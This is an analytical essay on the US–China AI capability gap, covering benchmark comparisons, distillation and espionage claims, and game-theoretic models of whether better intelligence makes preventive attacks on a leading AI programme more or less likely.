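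Harder tests separated Kimi K3 from the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, is more favorable. It suggests that the gap to the frontier may be shrinking on some long cyber tasks, because Kimi K3 could solve problems that no publicly evaluated model had solved by the end of 2025.

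Even when the scores are agreed, there is more than one way to convert them into months. Models come out at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight counting from GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a line between the two, which gives about seven. Epoch's May estimate is similarly ambiguous. It put the average gap at four months and at 8 points, but at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points take almost seven months.

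News reports often give a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Such a figure can shrink without the laggard catching up. If one model's odds of solving any task are always 2.7 times another's, the two might score 62% and 38% on a hard test, which puts the second model 39% behind. On an easy test they might score 95% and 88%, a gap of less than 8%.

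The percentage gap also depends on the index used. On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compared the best models on the Artificial Analysis index, which had recently changed its method. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, so the Chinese model was 28% behind. Anyone who treated these two figures as a trend would wrongly conclude that China had fallen far behind in a month.

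### Who can test what

All these estimates compare systems that outsiders can use, because evaluators can't test a model without access to it. Nobody outside the companies knows well how long they hold new models back before release. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, a seven-month lag between releases means a nine-month gap between laboratories (7 + 3 − 1).

The two governments don't have equal access to released models either. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines. It also tested American models, including Claude Mythos Preview, with some of the companies' safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide their abilities. A Chinese evaluator using the public versions would run into those refusals and could easily underestimate American cyber ability. If Beijing relied on its own companies' scores, it might think China had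 almost caught up. Washington can measure the gap between released models more accurately than Beijing can, though Hendrycks may be right that China's spies see more of American laboratories than American spies see of Chinese ones.

### What DeepSeek's R1 did to American estimates

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when many Americans assumed that China was well behind. Investors sold Nvidia shares, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. People were especially struck by DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $6 million, although that covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not the earlier experiments.

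The comparison with Sputnik fits in a way Andreessen may not have intended, because Sputnik was a real achievement that also helped persuade Americans of a missile gap that did not exist. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model and came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* it did not catch up with the leaders. An improved R1 in May 2025 scored 142 on Epoch's index, six weeks after OpenAI's o3 had scored 147. The fall in share prices isn't much of a guide to the gap, since investors were judging how many chips AI companies would need to buy.

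Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. If so, R1, the most famous Chinese model, was a weaker sign of catching up than some later models.

Americans may have underestimated China before DeepSeek released R1, but some have probably overestimated it since. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI argues that Chinese models have consistently trailed in tests over the past year, but many Americans talk as if China were about to win. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian attributes this to the lasting shock of DeepSeek and to a habit of mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would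 be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to the test results, and concluded that "every month counts". He and Qian roughly agree on the size of the gap but draw different conclusions from it. Tests of released models can't rule out a secret Chinese advance, though they are evidence against the claim that China has visibly caught up.

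If Burdette and Demelash are right that a state with an AGI monopoly is the more likely attacker, exaggerating China's progress could become dangerous once the United States had such a monopoly. So far the pressure has been over trade and regulation. Within a week of Kimi K3's release, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American AI policy was at a crossroads. El Financiero describes a ban on Chinese models as a possibility.

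### How Chinese leaders describe their position

Chinese leaders have publicly admitted to being behind. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China must face up to its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, and he stressed putting AI to practical use. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so a country could meet them with year-old models.

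Some Chinese researchers have been blunter. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned that good Chinese open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might be widening. Lin Junyang, who then led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less. He pointed out that American companies could put enormous computing power into next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

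Five months after Tang's warning, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then only two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tang and his company could both be right, since a company can be close on coding and far behind elsewhere. They were also speaking to different audiences. A company has a reason to tell customers that its model is nearly the best in the world, while a researcher who wants more chips and public money has a reason to say that China is falling behind.

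These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing believes in private. China Daily is a state newspaper that publishes in English, so its 3% figure may reflect what the government wants foreigners to think. Xi's speech is better evidence, because he was addressing officials whose help he needed, and admitting weakness did not flatter him. But he may have been thinking of chips and basic research at least as much as the best models, and he did not estimate the gap in months.

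### Espionage and copying

The American AI Action Plan directs the intelligence agencies, working with CAISI and others, to prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Neither document includes any findings from this work.

In the clearest proven theft, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, finding that he meant the theft to benefit China. The verdict didn't establish that a Chinese intelligence service had sent him, or that anyone in Beijing learned how good Google's best internal models were.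 Plans for a data centre would help a state that was behind to catch up, but it would learn little from them about the size of the gap.

Accusations of copying are more common and harder to check. One form of this copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

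Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, so its claim deserves some weight, but it identified the culprits from records that outsiders can't inspect. It also has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's answers, though its models may have absorbed some from the web. The theft from Google has been proven in court, whereas the large-scale copying of Claude is a detailed accusation by Anthropic, and how much the copying helped is an estimate.

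ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The article calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to reduce wind resistance. Distillation is one way of drafting. Chinese companies can also use methods that Americans have already shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, read papers and blog posts, hear ideas from people in the same circles, or benefit from spying.

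Copying American models may also leave gaps in what a model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, which is training on another model's answers, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. This would make sense if American models refused the most dangerous requests, since the copy can't learn from answers they never gave. A copied model could then look close to the frontier in everyday work but be much further behind at cyberattacks, which matter in war.

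The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened its rules on data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that American companies have made their models harder to distil. It says the lag could reach nine months. Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to chips, so a lull in Chinese releases does not necessarily mean concealment.

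### Following instead of attacking

Beijing might know all this and still not care much about being first. Mueller suggests in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that China could be a "fast follower" that copies American AI and puts it to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would cut off its source of ideas.

Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may come from making a country's arms industry far more efficient, which would require solving political and organisational problems as well as technical ones. If he is right, a government good at reorganising its industry could gain more military strength from a seven-month-old model than a rival gains from the newest one.

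A state with this view can know how far behind it is and still not attack. Suppose China has the first section's 20% threshold for attacking and knows it is seven months behind, but thinks such a lead has only a 5% chance of proving decisive. More accurate information about the lag won't change its decision unless it also changes that 5%. An attack would also do China more harm, because it would lose access to American ideas. If that loss were a tenth as large as the loss from a decisive American advantage, the threshold would rise from 20% to 30%.

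ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about delaying releases. If following American models is worth six months of progress to China, the gap may hardly change when American companies delay their releases by six months, because Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. An attack that halted American releases would have some of the same effect, slowing the follower as well as the leader.

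It isn't certain that Beijing has chosen this strategy. Xi's emphasis on practical use and the AI Plus targets fit it well, but would also fit a country that wanted to be first and lacked the chips. Some Chinese companies aim for more than practical use. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point toward artificial superintelligence. A strategy of following also works only if the follower can keep up. If the leader automated its research and its lead grew from seven months to several years, China would have to reconsider, perhaps quite late.

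American policy could also make following the United States less attractive to China. Washington and the American AI companies have good reasons to want to stop distillation, theft and chip smuggling. But if they succeeded completely, China's lag might double, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and China would no longer lose a source of ideas by attacking American laboratories.

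## Whether better information brings an attack forward or prevents it

If China came to have less to lose by attacking, whether it attacked would depend more on what it knew about American progress, and on how much Washington thought China knew. In the earlier examples, the chance that the leader was close to a decisive advantage was fixed, and the laggard tried to estimate it. But a leader has less reason to pursue such an advantage if it expects its rival to detect the attempt, and it may decide not to try. Game theorists have modelled this for nuclear weapons programmes, and several of their models imply that better intelligence makes attacks rarer. This may not hold for AI, because the models rely on assumptions that fit nuclear weapons better than software.

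### A game with no warning

Suppose the leader can build a system that gives it a decisive advantage. The leader loses 20 by building it and gains 80 if the laggard doesn't attack. The laggard loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if the leader builds the system and isn't stopped. An attack always succeeds, and it hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader has built anything.

If the laggard can see what the leader is doing before deciding whether to attack, there is no war. The laggard would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by letting the leader build, so it would attack a leader that was building. The leader foresees this and doesn't build, so the laggard has no reason to attack.

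If the laggard sees nothing, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. A laggard that never attacked would tempt the leader to build every time, and it would then want to attack. A laggard that always attacked would stop the leader from building, which would make the attacks pointless. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the leader builds with probability q and the laggard attacks with probability a, such that

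100q = 20, so q = 0.2

80(1 − a) = 20, so a = 0.75.

The laggard attacks three times in four. Because it can't tell when the leader is building, four in five of its attacks hit a leader that was not building. These probabilities can mean that the governments choose at random, or they can describe how unsure each side is about what the other will do.

The leader builds 20% of the time, which matches the laggard's threshold for attacking in the first section, because the laggard would attack every time if the leader built any more often. Secrecy also leaves both sides worse off. The laggard loses 20 on average whether it attacks or waits, but loses nothing when it can see what the leader is doing. The leader only breaks even on building, and it faces a 75% chance of attack.

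### Detecting some of the attempts

Most intelligence services can detect some of what a rival is doing, but not all of it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses that case with two players, a "target" that might arm and a "deterrer" that fears it will. The target secretly decides whether to pay for a build-up that takes effect in the next period. The deterrer then gets a signal that may reveal a build-up but never gives a false alarm. The deterrer can then attack or offer the target a share of whatever they are disputing. If it doesn't attack, any build-up takes effect and the two bargain again under the resulting balance of power.

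War can break out in this model only if the shift in power is worth more to the target than the build-up costs, the shift would hurt the deterrer more than a preventive war would, and the signal is too weak to deter the target. If a war would hurt the deterrer more than the shift would, there is peace, but the target arms.

We can apply Debs and Monteiro's formulas to the small game, with the laggard as the deterrer. In the table, we assume that an attack harms the leader only by wrecking what the leader has built. Any further harm would make the leader easier to deter.

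| Chance of detecting a build-up | Leader builds | Laggard attacks | Attacks that hit a leader not building | Leader builds and escapes attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 75% | 80% | 5% |
| 25% | 25% | 69% | 73% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 58% | 57% | 8% |
| 70% | 45% | 43% | 21% | 11% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | none | 0% |

Better detection makes attacks rarer and more likely to hit a leader that is actually building, which Debs and Monteiro prove for the general case. But until the chance of detection reaches 75%, better detection also makes the leader more likely to build, and more likely to build without being attacked. A laggard with a good source is less inclined to attack when the source reports no building, and the leader takes advantage of this.

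The laggard's average loss stays at 20 until detection reaches 75%, then drops to zero. A government that improved its detection from 25% to 70% would therefore gain nothing for itself, although it would start fewer wars. The earlier formula for deterrence by sabotage also gives 75%, since the leader would gain 60 after costs from a successful bid and lose 20 from a failed one.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. A target that fears an effective attack seldom arms, so an attacker without good evidence will usually be wrong. Mistaken attacks also become more likely when the attacker loses less by attacking, as might be the case with covert cyberattacks. If the laggard lost 10 instead of 20 by attacking and had no warning at all, the leader would build only 10% of the time and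 nine attacks in ten would be mistaken.

### Whether the Iraq war was a rational mistake

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), part of a blog debate, uses the model to explain the American-led invasion of 2003. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American leaders trusted their intelligence agencies less and worried more about Iraq passing a nuclear weapon to terrorists. In the model, both changes make war more likely, even if the target is doing nothing new. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat a small chance of catastrophe as a certainty. In terms of the first section's rule, this "one percent doctrine" means attacking when p is only 0.01.

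The model also gives a reason why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which really did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage to American allies with conventional weapons, and Debs and Monteiro think that a North Korean bomb would have changed the balance of power less than an Iraqi one. Game Theory 101's *Why did the Iraq War happen?* uses a simpler guessing game to make a similar point, that a preventive war can have been rational even if it looks silly in retrospect.

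The political scientist David Lake thinks irrationality played a larger part. In Debs and Monteiro's summary, he argues that the US government ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes and did not get the best available information about what a war would cost. Debs and Monteiro reply that the evidence before the war was ambiguous, and that a government that was very afraid of missing a real programme could reasonably decide to attack.

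Lake's account seems closer to what happened in the last few months before the invasion of Iraq, when the inspectors' reports did not change the decision. This matters beyond Iraq because the models assume that governments revise their beliefs when their intelligence improves. If a government doesn't revise its beliefs, more accurate reports won't prevent an attack.

### Waiting for the last safe moment

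In Debs and Monteiro's basic game, the deterrer has one chance to attack before the balance of power shifts. A state that is behind in an AI race would have many chances and would have to choose among them. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that invests in a nuclear programme over a long period while a second state has imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two states make a deal, the second state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks.

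Luck determines when the programme advances and when the other state finds out. Bas and Coe show that this luck alone can produce surprise bombs, crises over how far a programme has got, and mistaken wars. Once the builder has its weapon, the danger of preventive war is over, and Bas and Coe prove that the other state will then offer terms the builder accepts.

An example shows why a state would wait, using the same costs of 20 for an attack and 100 for an unstopped leader. Suppose that in any month there is a chance f that the leader gives up by itself, and a chance h that it finishes before the laggard notices. If the laggard waits a month and then attacks if it still can and still needs to, its average loss is

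100h + 20(1 − h − f) = 20 + 80h − 20f.

Let f be the chance each month that the leader will give up, and h the chance of missing the finish. Attacking now means a loss of 20, so the laggard does better to wait as long as h is less than a quarter of f. If f is 5%, the laggard should wait until h reaches 1.25%.

If the leader has a 2% chance of finishing in the coming month, a laggard that would miss 90% of such finishes faces a 1.8% risk of missing one, so it should attack now. A better-informed laggard that would miss only half faces a 1% risk and can wait until the leader's chance of finishing reaches 2.5% a month. By then the leader may have given up or agreed to a deal.

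So a good source delays an attack, because it lets the laggard decide later. But the source's first report can still bring an attack forward, at least when the news is worse than the laggard expected. If the same well-informed laggard learns that the leader's chance of finishing next month is really 4%, its risk doubles to 2% and it should attack at once.

Waiting also works only if the danger rises slowly enough for the laggard to react. If the chance of a finish jumped from 1% to 30% between two monthly reports, the best moment to attack would already have passed. In the earlier example of an AI recursion that doubled in speed every two months, half of the year's progress came in the last two months. A laggard following Bas and Coe's strategy in that case would rely most on its spies during those months, when they had the least time to report.

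In a separate article, Bas and Coe find that the two states are most likely to reach a deal very early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous to the builder, and it is enforced by the threat of immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A builder that expects a generous late offer will turn down an early one and carry on. If this applies to AI, the leading state might refuse limits for years because it expects a better offer once its rival is frightened. The two would then be negotiating when a mistake was most likely to cause an attack.

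Policies meant to slow a nuclear programme, such as sabotage and better intelligence, may discourage some states from seeking a bomb but encourage others. Bas and Coe reach this conclusion in work summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*.

### Intelligence that errs in both directions

A spy service can miss a real programme or report one that doesn't exist. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models both errors in a game between two states. One state decides in secret whether to build a bomb. If it doesn't build one, it can open its facilities to prove it, which ends the game peacefully. If it keeps them closed, the other state's spy service reports either a bomb or no bomb, and both states know how often such reports are right. The other state then decides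 whether to attack. It would rather attack by mistake than leave a real bomb alone.

It also doesn't know how much openness would harm the builder. Some governments would rather face an attack than let inspectors see everything. Saddam Hussein's government, which kept its rivals guessing about its weapons, may have been one of them.

For a builder that badly wants a bomb, the outcome depends on whether the intelligence is more accurate than a certain threshold. Let the builder's payoff be 1 if it gets the bomb unharmed and 0 if it builds and suffers an attack. Having no bomb is worth w in peace and r under attack. The threshold is

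(1 − r) / (1 − r + w).

Jelnov and colleagues give an example with r = 0.1 and w = 0.15, for which the formula yields a threshold of about 86%, although the article prints 82%. They set the accuracy of the intelligence at 80%, below either figure. The attacker then strikes after every report of a bomb. When there is no bomb and its intelligence correctly reports none, it still strikes 37.5% of the time. The overall chance of an attack is 73%.

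If the accuracy rises to 90%, the chance of an attack is only about 18% under the same formulas. The attacker never strikes after a report of no bomb, and it ignores about one warning in twenty. Most of the change comes from the builder, which now expects to be found out, so the chance that it builds falls from 74% to 11%. Because bombs have become rare, a warning has only a 53% chance of being true, even with 90% accuracy.

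Small improvements can instead encourage the builder to build, as in Debs and Monteiro's game. If the accuracy in this example rises from 60% to 80%, the chance that a builder that will not open its facilities builds rises from 63% to 82%. The attacker still strikes after every warning, but it now trusts reports of no bomb enough to strike less often after them.

Both sides gain from accurate intelligence, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the builder might even want to leak information to its enemy's spies. But accurate spying also gives the builder less reason to accept inspections. If the spying is 80% accurate, a builder that loses little by being open will open its facilities to avoid an attack. If it is 90% accurate, the same builder keeps them closed, because an innocent state is already fairly safe.

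### Suspicion that the leader can blind its rival

The leader may be able to corrupt its rival's intelligence, for example by feeding false reports to the rival's spies. *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024) adds this possibility to a similar game without inspections. Only the state that might build knows whether it can disrupt the other's intelligence. If it does, the intelligence report is no better than a coin toss. It disrupts the report only when it is building, because a state that isn't building wants the other to learn the truth.

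Ma and colleagues find that as the attacker grows more suspicious of disruption, it becomes more aggressive, and the builder, whether or not it can disrupt anything, becomes more cautious. The greater suspicion benefits no one and usually leaves everyone worse off.

Their formulas show how sharp the change can be. Suppose intelligence is 90% accurate when nobody interferes with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the builder values peace without a weapon at 0.6 and being attacked without one at 0.3, while the attacker values a justified attack at 0.7 and a mistaken one at 0.2. If the attacker puts the chance of disruption below about 19%, it attacks after 46% of warnings. Above that level, it attacks after 85%. The risk of an attack on an innocent state rises from about 5% to about 9%, even if that state could not have disrupted the intelligence.

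A builder might therefore like to give up its ability to disrupt, but nobody would believe that it had. However suspicious its rival is, a state does at least as well with the ability as without it, and if the rival became convinced that the ability was gone, the state would have a strong reason to use it.

In the first section's example, concealment prevented attacks by weakening the laggard's warnings, but the chance of a dangerous programme was fixed at 10% regardless of what the laggard could see. In Ma and colleagues' game, a leader that can hide is more tempted to build. The attacker knows this and makes up for its poorer warnings by acting on more of them.

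This result assumes that each side knows how suspicious the other is and how good its spies are. Ma and colleagues give an example in which only the attacker knows its own level of suspicion. The more suspicious attacker does better, with an average payoff of 0.74 against 0.61. The American government doesn't know how well Chinese spies can see into American laboratories, so it can't work out how careful it needs to be. A leader that underestimates its rival's intelligence may build and provoke an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

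### When the leader can't hold back its companies

All these models treat the builder as a single decision-maker that can choose not to build. In an AI race, companies do most of the building, and they have customers and investors to satisfy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that governments guide the companies' choices. This assumption is convenient for modeling two countries, but the US government might not have that control when it needs it.

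If the leader's companies in the small game have a 10% chance of building the dangerous system, whatever either government does, a laggard that can't observe their work expects to lose 10 by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it never attacks. A laggard that can observe it fully attacks whenever the companies are building the system, and its average loss is 2 instead of 10. Better information helps the laggard here, but it also raises the chance of an attack from zero to 10%.

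If the companies instead have a 50% chance of building the system, a laggard with no information expects to lose 50 by waiting, so it always attacks. With perfect information, it attacks only half the time. So when threats can't change what the leader does, better information prevents some attacks by a laggard that would otherwise always attack, and causes some by a laggard that would otherwise wait.

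The original game ended peacefully because the leader feared being seen. A government could benefit from that fear only if it could stop its own companies and the laggard believed that it could. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, so their model can explain why neither slows down but not when one would attack.

### When an attack only buys time

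The small game also assumes that an attack always succeeds. An attack on data centres would more likely delay an AI programme than end it, because the leader would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models.

Suppose an attack saves the laggard only 40 of the 100 it would otherwise lose, and leaves the leader with 48 of the 80 it would otherwise gain. A laggard that sees the leader building will attack, since it loses 20 by attacking and saves 40. The leader will build anyway if the attack does less than 28 of further damage, because 48 exceeds the 20 that building uses up by more than that damage. War is then certain, even though both sides know everything. If an attack would save the laggard only 15, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking, the leader builds in peace. Visibility prevents war in this game only if an attack would ruin the leader's bid or hurt it badly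 in some other way.

Debs and Monteiro also analyse attacks that only delay, in a version of their model with no fixed end. A war stops the target from arming for a set number of periods, after which it can try again. Suppose the deterrer values each year 10% less than the year before, and loses 20 by going to war. If the war stops the target from arming for one year, it is worthwhile only when the deterrer would lose more than about 12 a year from the shift in power. If the war stops the target for five years, that figure falls to about 5. A short delay therefore justifies an attack only against a very large threat, such as the one AI pessimists expect.

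Offering the target concessions not to arm can also fail, even when both states care a great deal about the future. Larger concessions make an attack more attractive to the deterrer, because a successful attack would free it from making them for a while. In their piece on Iraq, Debs and Monteiro also opposed a limited strike on Iran, partly because they expected its nuclear programme to continue afterwards and perhaps intensify.

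If each side can slow the other but not stop it, they may keep sabotaging each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of the one-shot game, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Repeating the game, adding the chance of a destabilising "wonder weapon" and allowing preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that could hurt both countries, such as AI misuse or loss of control over AI.

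### When progress has no single step

Most of these games treat building as a single act, which fits a bomb programme because the state either gets a bomb or doesn't. An AI leader might instead gain its advantage in ten steps, each of which lowers the laggard's payoff by 10. No single step then justifies an attack that lowers that payoff by 20. The laggard should attack only if it thinks at least three more steps will follow if it does nothing. Even if it knew exactly where the leader stands today, it would still have to forecast the number of future steps.

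Most models of the commitment problem assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* looks at states that must instead estimate future shifts from past and present strength. These states still sometimes fight to prevent a decline, but less often than those models predict.

Uncertainty about future progress may therefore restrain a state that knows exactly how far behind it is now. A reliable forecast of progress could do more to provoke an attack than a stolen model. In the ten-step example, a government that expects progress to stall after one more step will wait. If its analysts then convince it that progress will continue at the same rate, it will attack, even though the leader's current systems have not changed.

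The laggard also gains less from an attack the longer it waits. After eight steps only two remain, and stopping them gains the laggard no more than it loses by attacking. A laggard that spends the first eight steps looking for proof will therefore have waited too long to benefit from an attack.

### What players do in crisis games

Formal models leave out fear, confusion and bad advice. Crisis games bring some of this back by having people play the governments and make their decisions. The best-documented series on an AI race is Intelligence Rising, the 43 games in which Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that theft was common. All the teams, including those playing companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, try to develop "radically transformative AI".

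The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play, or less than five hours each. An outside expert led the structured questioning of the facilitators.

According to the facilitators, races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This looks like Bas and Coe's strategy of attacking when the rival's success seems imminent. But several teams often reached the goal at the same time, so a player who expected a single winner would often have been wrong. Players also sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

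In the games, players who were unsure of their rivals mostly tried to find out more. Cyber operations were widespread, especially for spying. When players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Governments tended to react late, which could itself be destabilising. After running the games, the facilitators were considerably more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

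Testing the models would require comparing players who had good intelligence with players who had poor intelligence. Neither the war games Abecassis has seen nor RAND's exercises on AGI make this comparison.

These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. When the facilitators say that something happened "often", they are giving their judgement, not a measured rate. Intelligence Rising is also partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Every team in it is pursuing transformative AI, so it can't show what leaders would do if they doubted that such AI was possible. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, and those players would presumably find it harder still to think like a member of the Politburo.

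Researchers could test the effect of information directly by running one game many times, with good intelligence in half the runs and poor intelligence in the rest. If poorly informed players attack in 60% of games and well-informed players in 40%, the researchers would need about 190 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is more than four times as many as Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in four years.

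## Whether a leader can disclose its position without arming its rival

If a clear view of the leader's position can prevent an attack, the leader could publish its results or admit inspectors instead of relying on its rival's spies to get the facts right. But information that reassures a rival can also help it attack or catch up. A list of data centres would show the rival where to strike, and a full account of how one laboratory doubled its pace of research could let another do the same.

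### The price of being watched

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off has ruled out arms control in most cases. Each side could gain by cheating on an agreement, so each needs to monitor the other. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and the two sides go on arming even though a deal would save them money. Their cases include the Cold War and Iraq after the 1991 war.

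Iraq shows how disclosure can conflict with security. United Nations inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's security services, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. An inspection thorough enough to show that Saddam had no hidden weapons would also have helped a hostile government locate him.

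An invented example shows how a deal over AI could fail in the same way. Suppose the laggard needs a 75% chance of detecting a bid for dominance, and the leader will accept monitoring only if an attack would have at most a 30% chance of crippling its programme. If inspectors only count chips at declared sites, the chance of detection is 60% and an attack's chance of success is 25%. If they are allowed inside, the chance of detection rises to 85%, but an attack's chance of success rises to 50%. The laggard rejects the first arrangement because it would detect too little, and the leader rejects the second because it would leave the programme too exposed, so they reach no agreement even if both sincerely want one. A tool that offered an 80% chance of detection and kept an attack's chance of success at 30% would make a deal possible.

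A laggard may value information about methods more than information about targets, as Stalin did. Disclosing methods shrinks the leader's lead, but it also weakens the laggard's reason to attack. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, lists technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make peace more attractive than an attack. Trump has ruled this out, saying in September 2026 that the United States was far ahead and that a country in the lead does not want to share, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

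### Why AI is a hard case

In their chapter of the same volume, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and occupies a narrow part of the economy, so inspectors can watch it without learning much else about a country. Civilian and military AI often work in the same way, and both are deeply embedded in the economy. An inspector might have to see nearly everything in a data centre, including its customers' commercial secrets, to be sure it was doing no military work.

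Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military uses of AI recognisable rather than limiting AI itself. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree on standards that set military systems apart, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for products that met the standards, and companies that ignored them could lose access to valuable markets.

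If this worked, Chinese observers could follow the spread of American military AI without entering commercial data centres. But a lagging state most fears the general model behind the military systems, which starts out as a civilian product. An intelligence recursion would look like ordinary commercial research, and the resulting model could help design weapons long before anyone labelled it military. A state could also secretly run an unmarked copy. The cartel would help a rival judge how the leader is using AI now, but it would reveal much less about how far ahead the leader is.

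### Showing strength and showing restraint

A leader can disclose its capabilities or its intentions, and the two may have opposite effects on the laggard's incentive to attack. In the earlier rule for when an attack is worthwhile, proof of a large lead raises p, the chance that the leader is heading for a decisive advantage. Evidence of restraint lowers h, the chance that the leader would turn that advantage against the laggard. If the laggard puts p at 50% and the leader then proves that it is about to gain a decisive advantage, p roughly doubles, so the leader must persuade the laggard to halve its estimate of h to keep it from becoming more inclined to attack.

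*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might lower h. Restraint here means deciding not to threaten another country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling", even if AI made this easy. It would not require the United States to slow down or share its technology. Patell and Guest see restraint as serving American interests rather than as a favour to China, because a preventive war would do great harm to the United States even if it won.

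No promise is likely to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to trample other states. But real governments will probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that Washington would use it that way. They may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint only has to last until they do.

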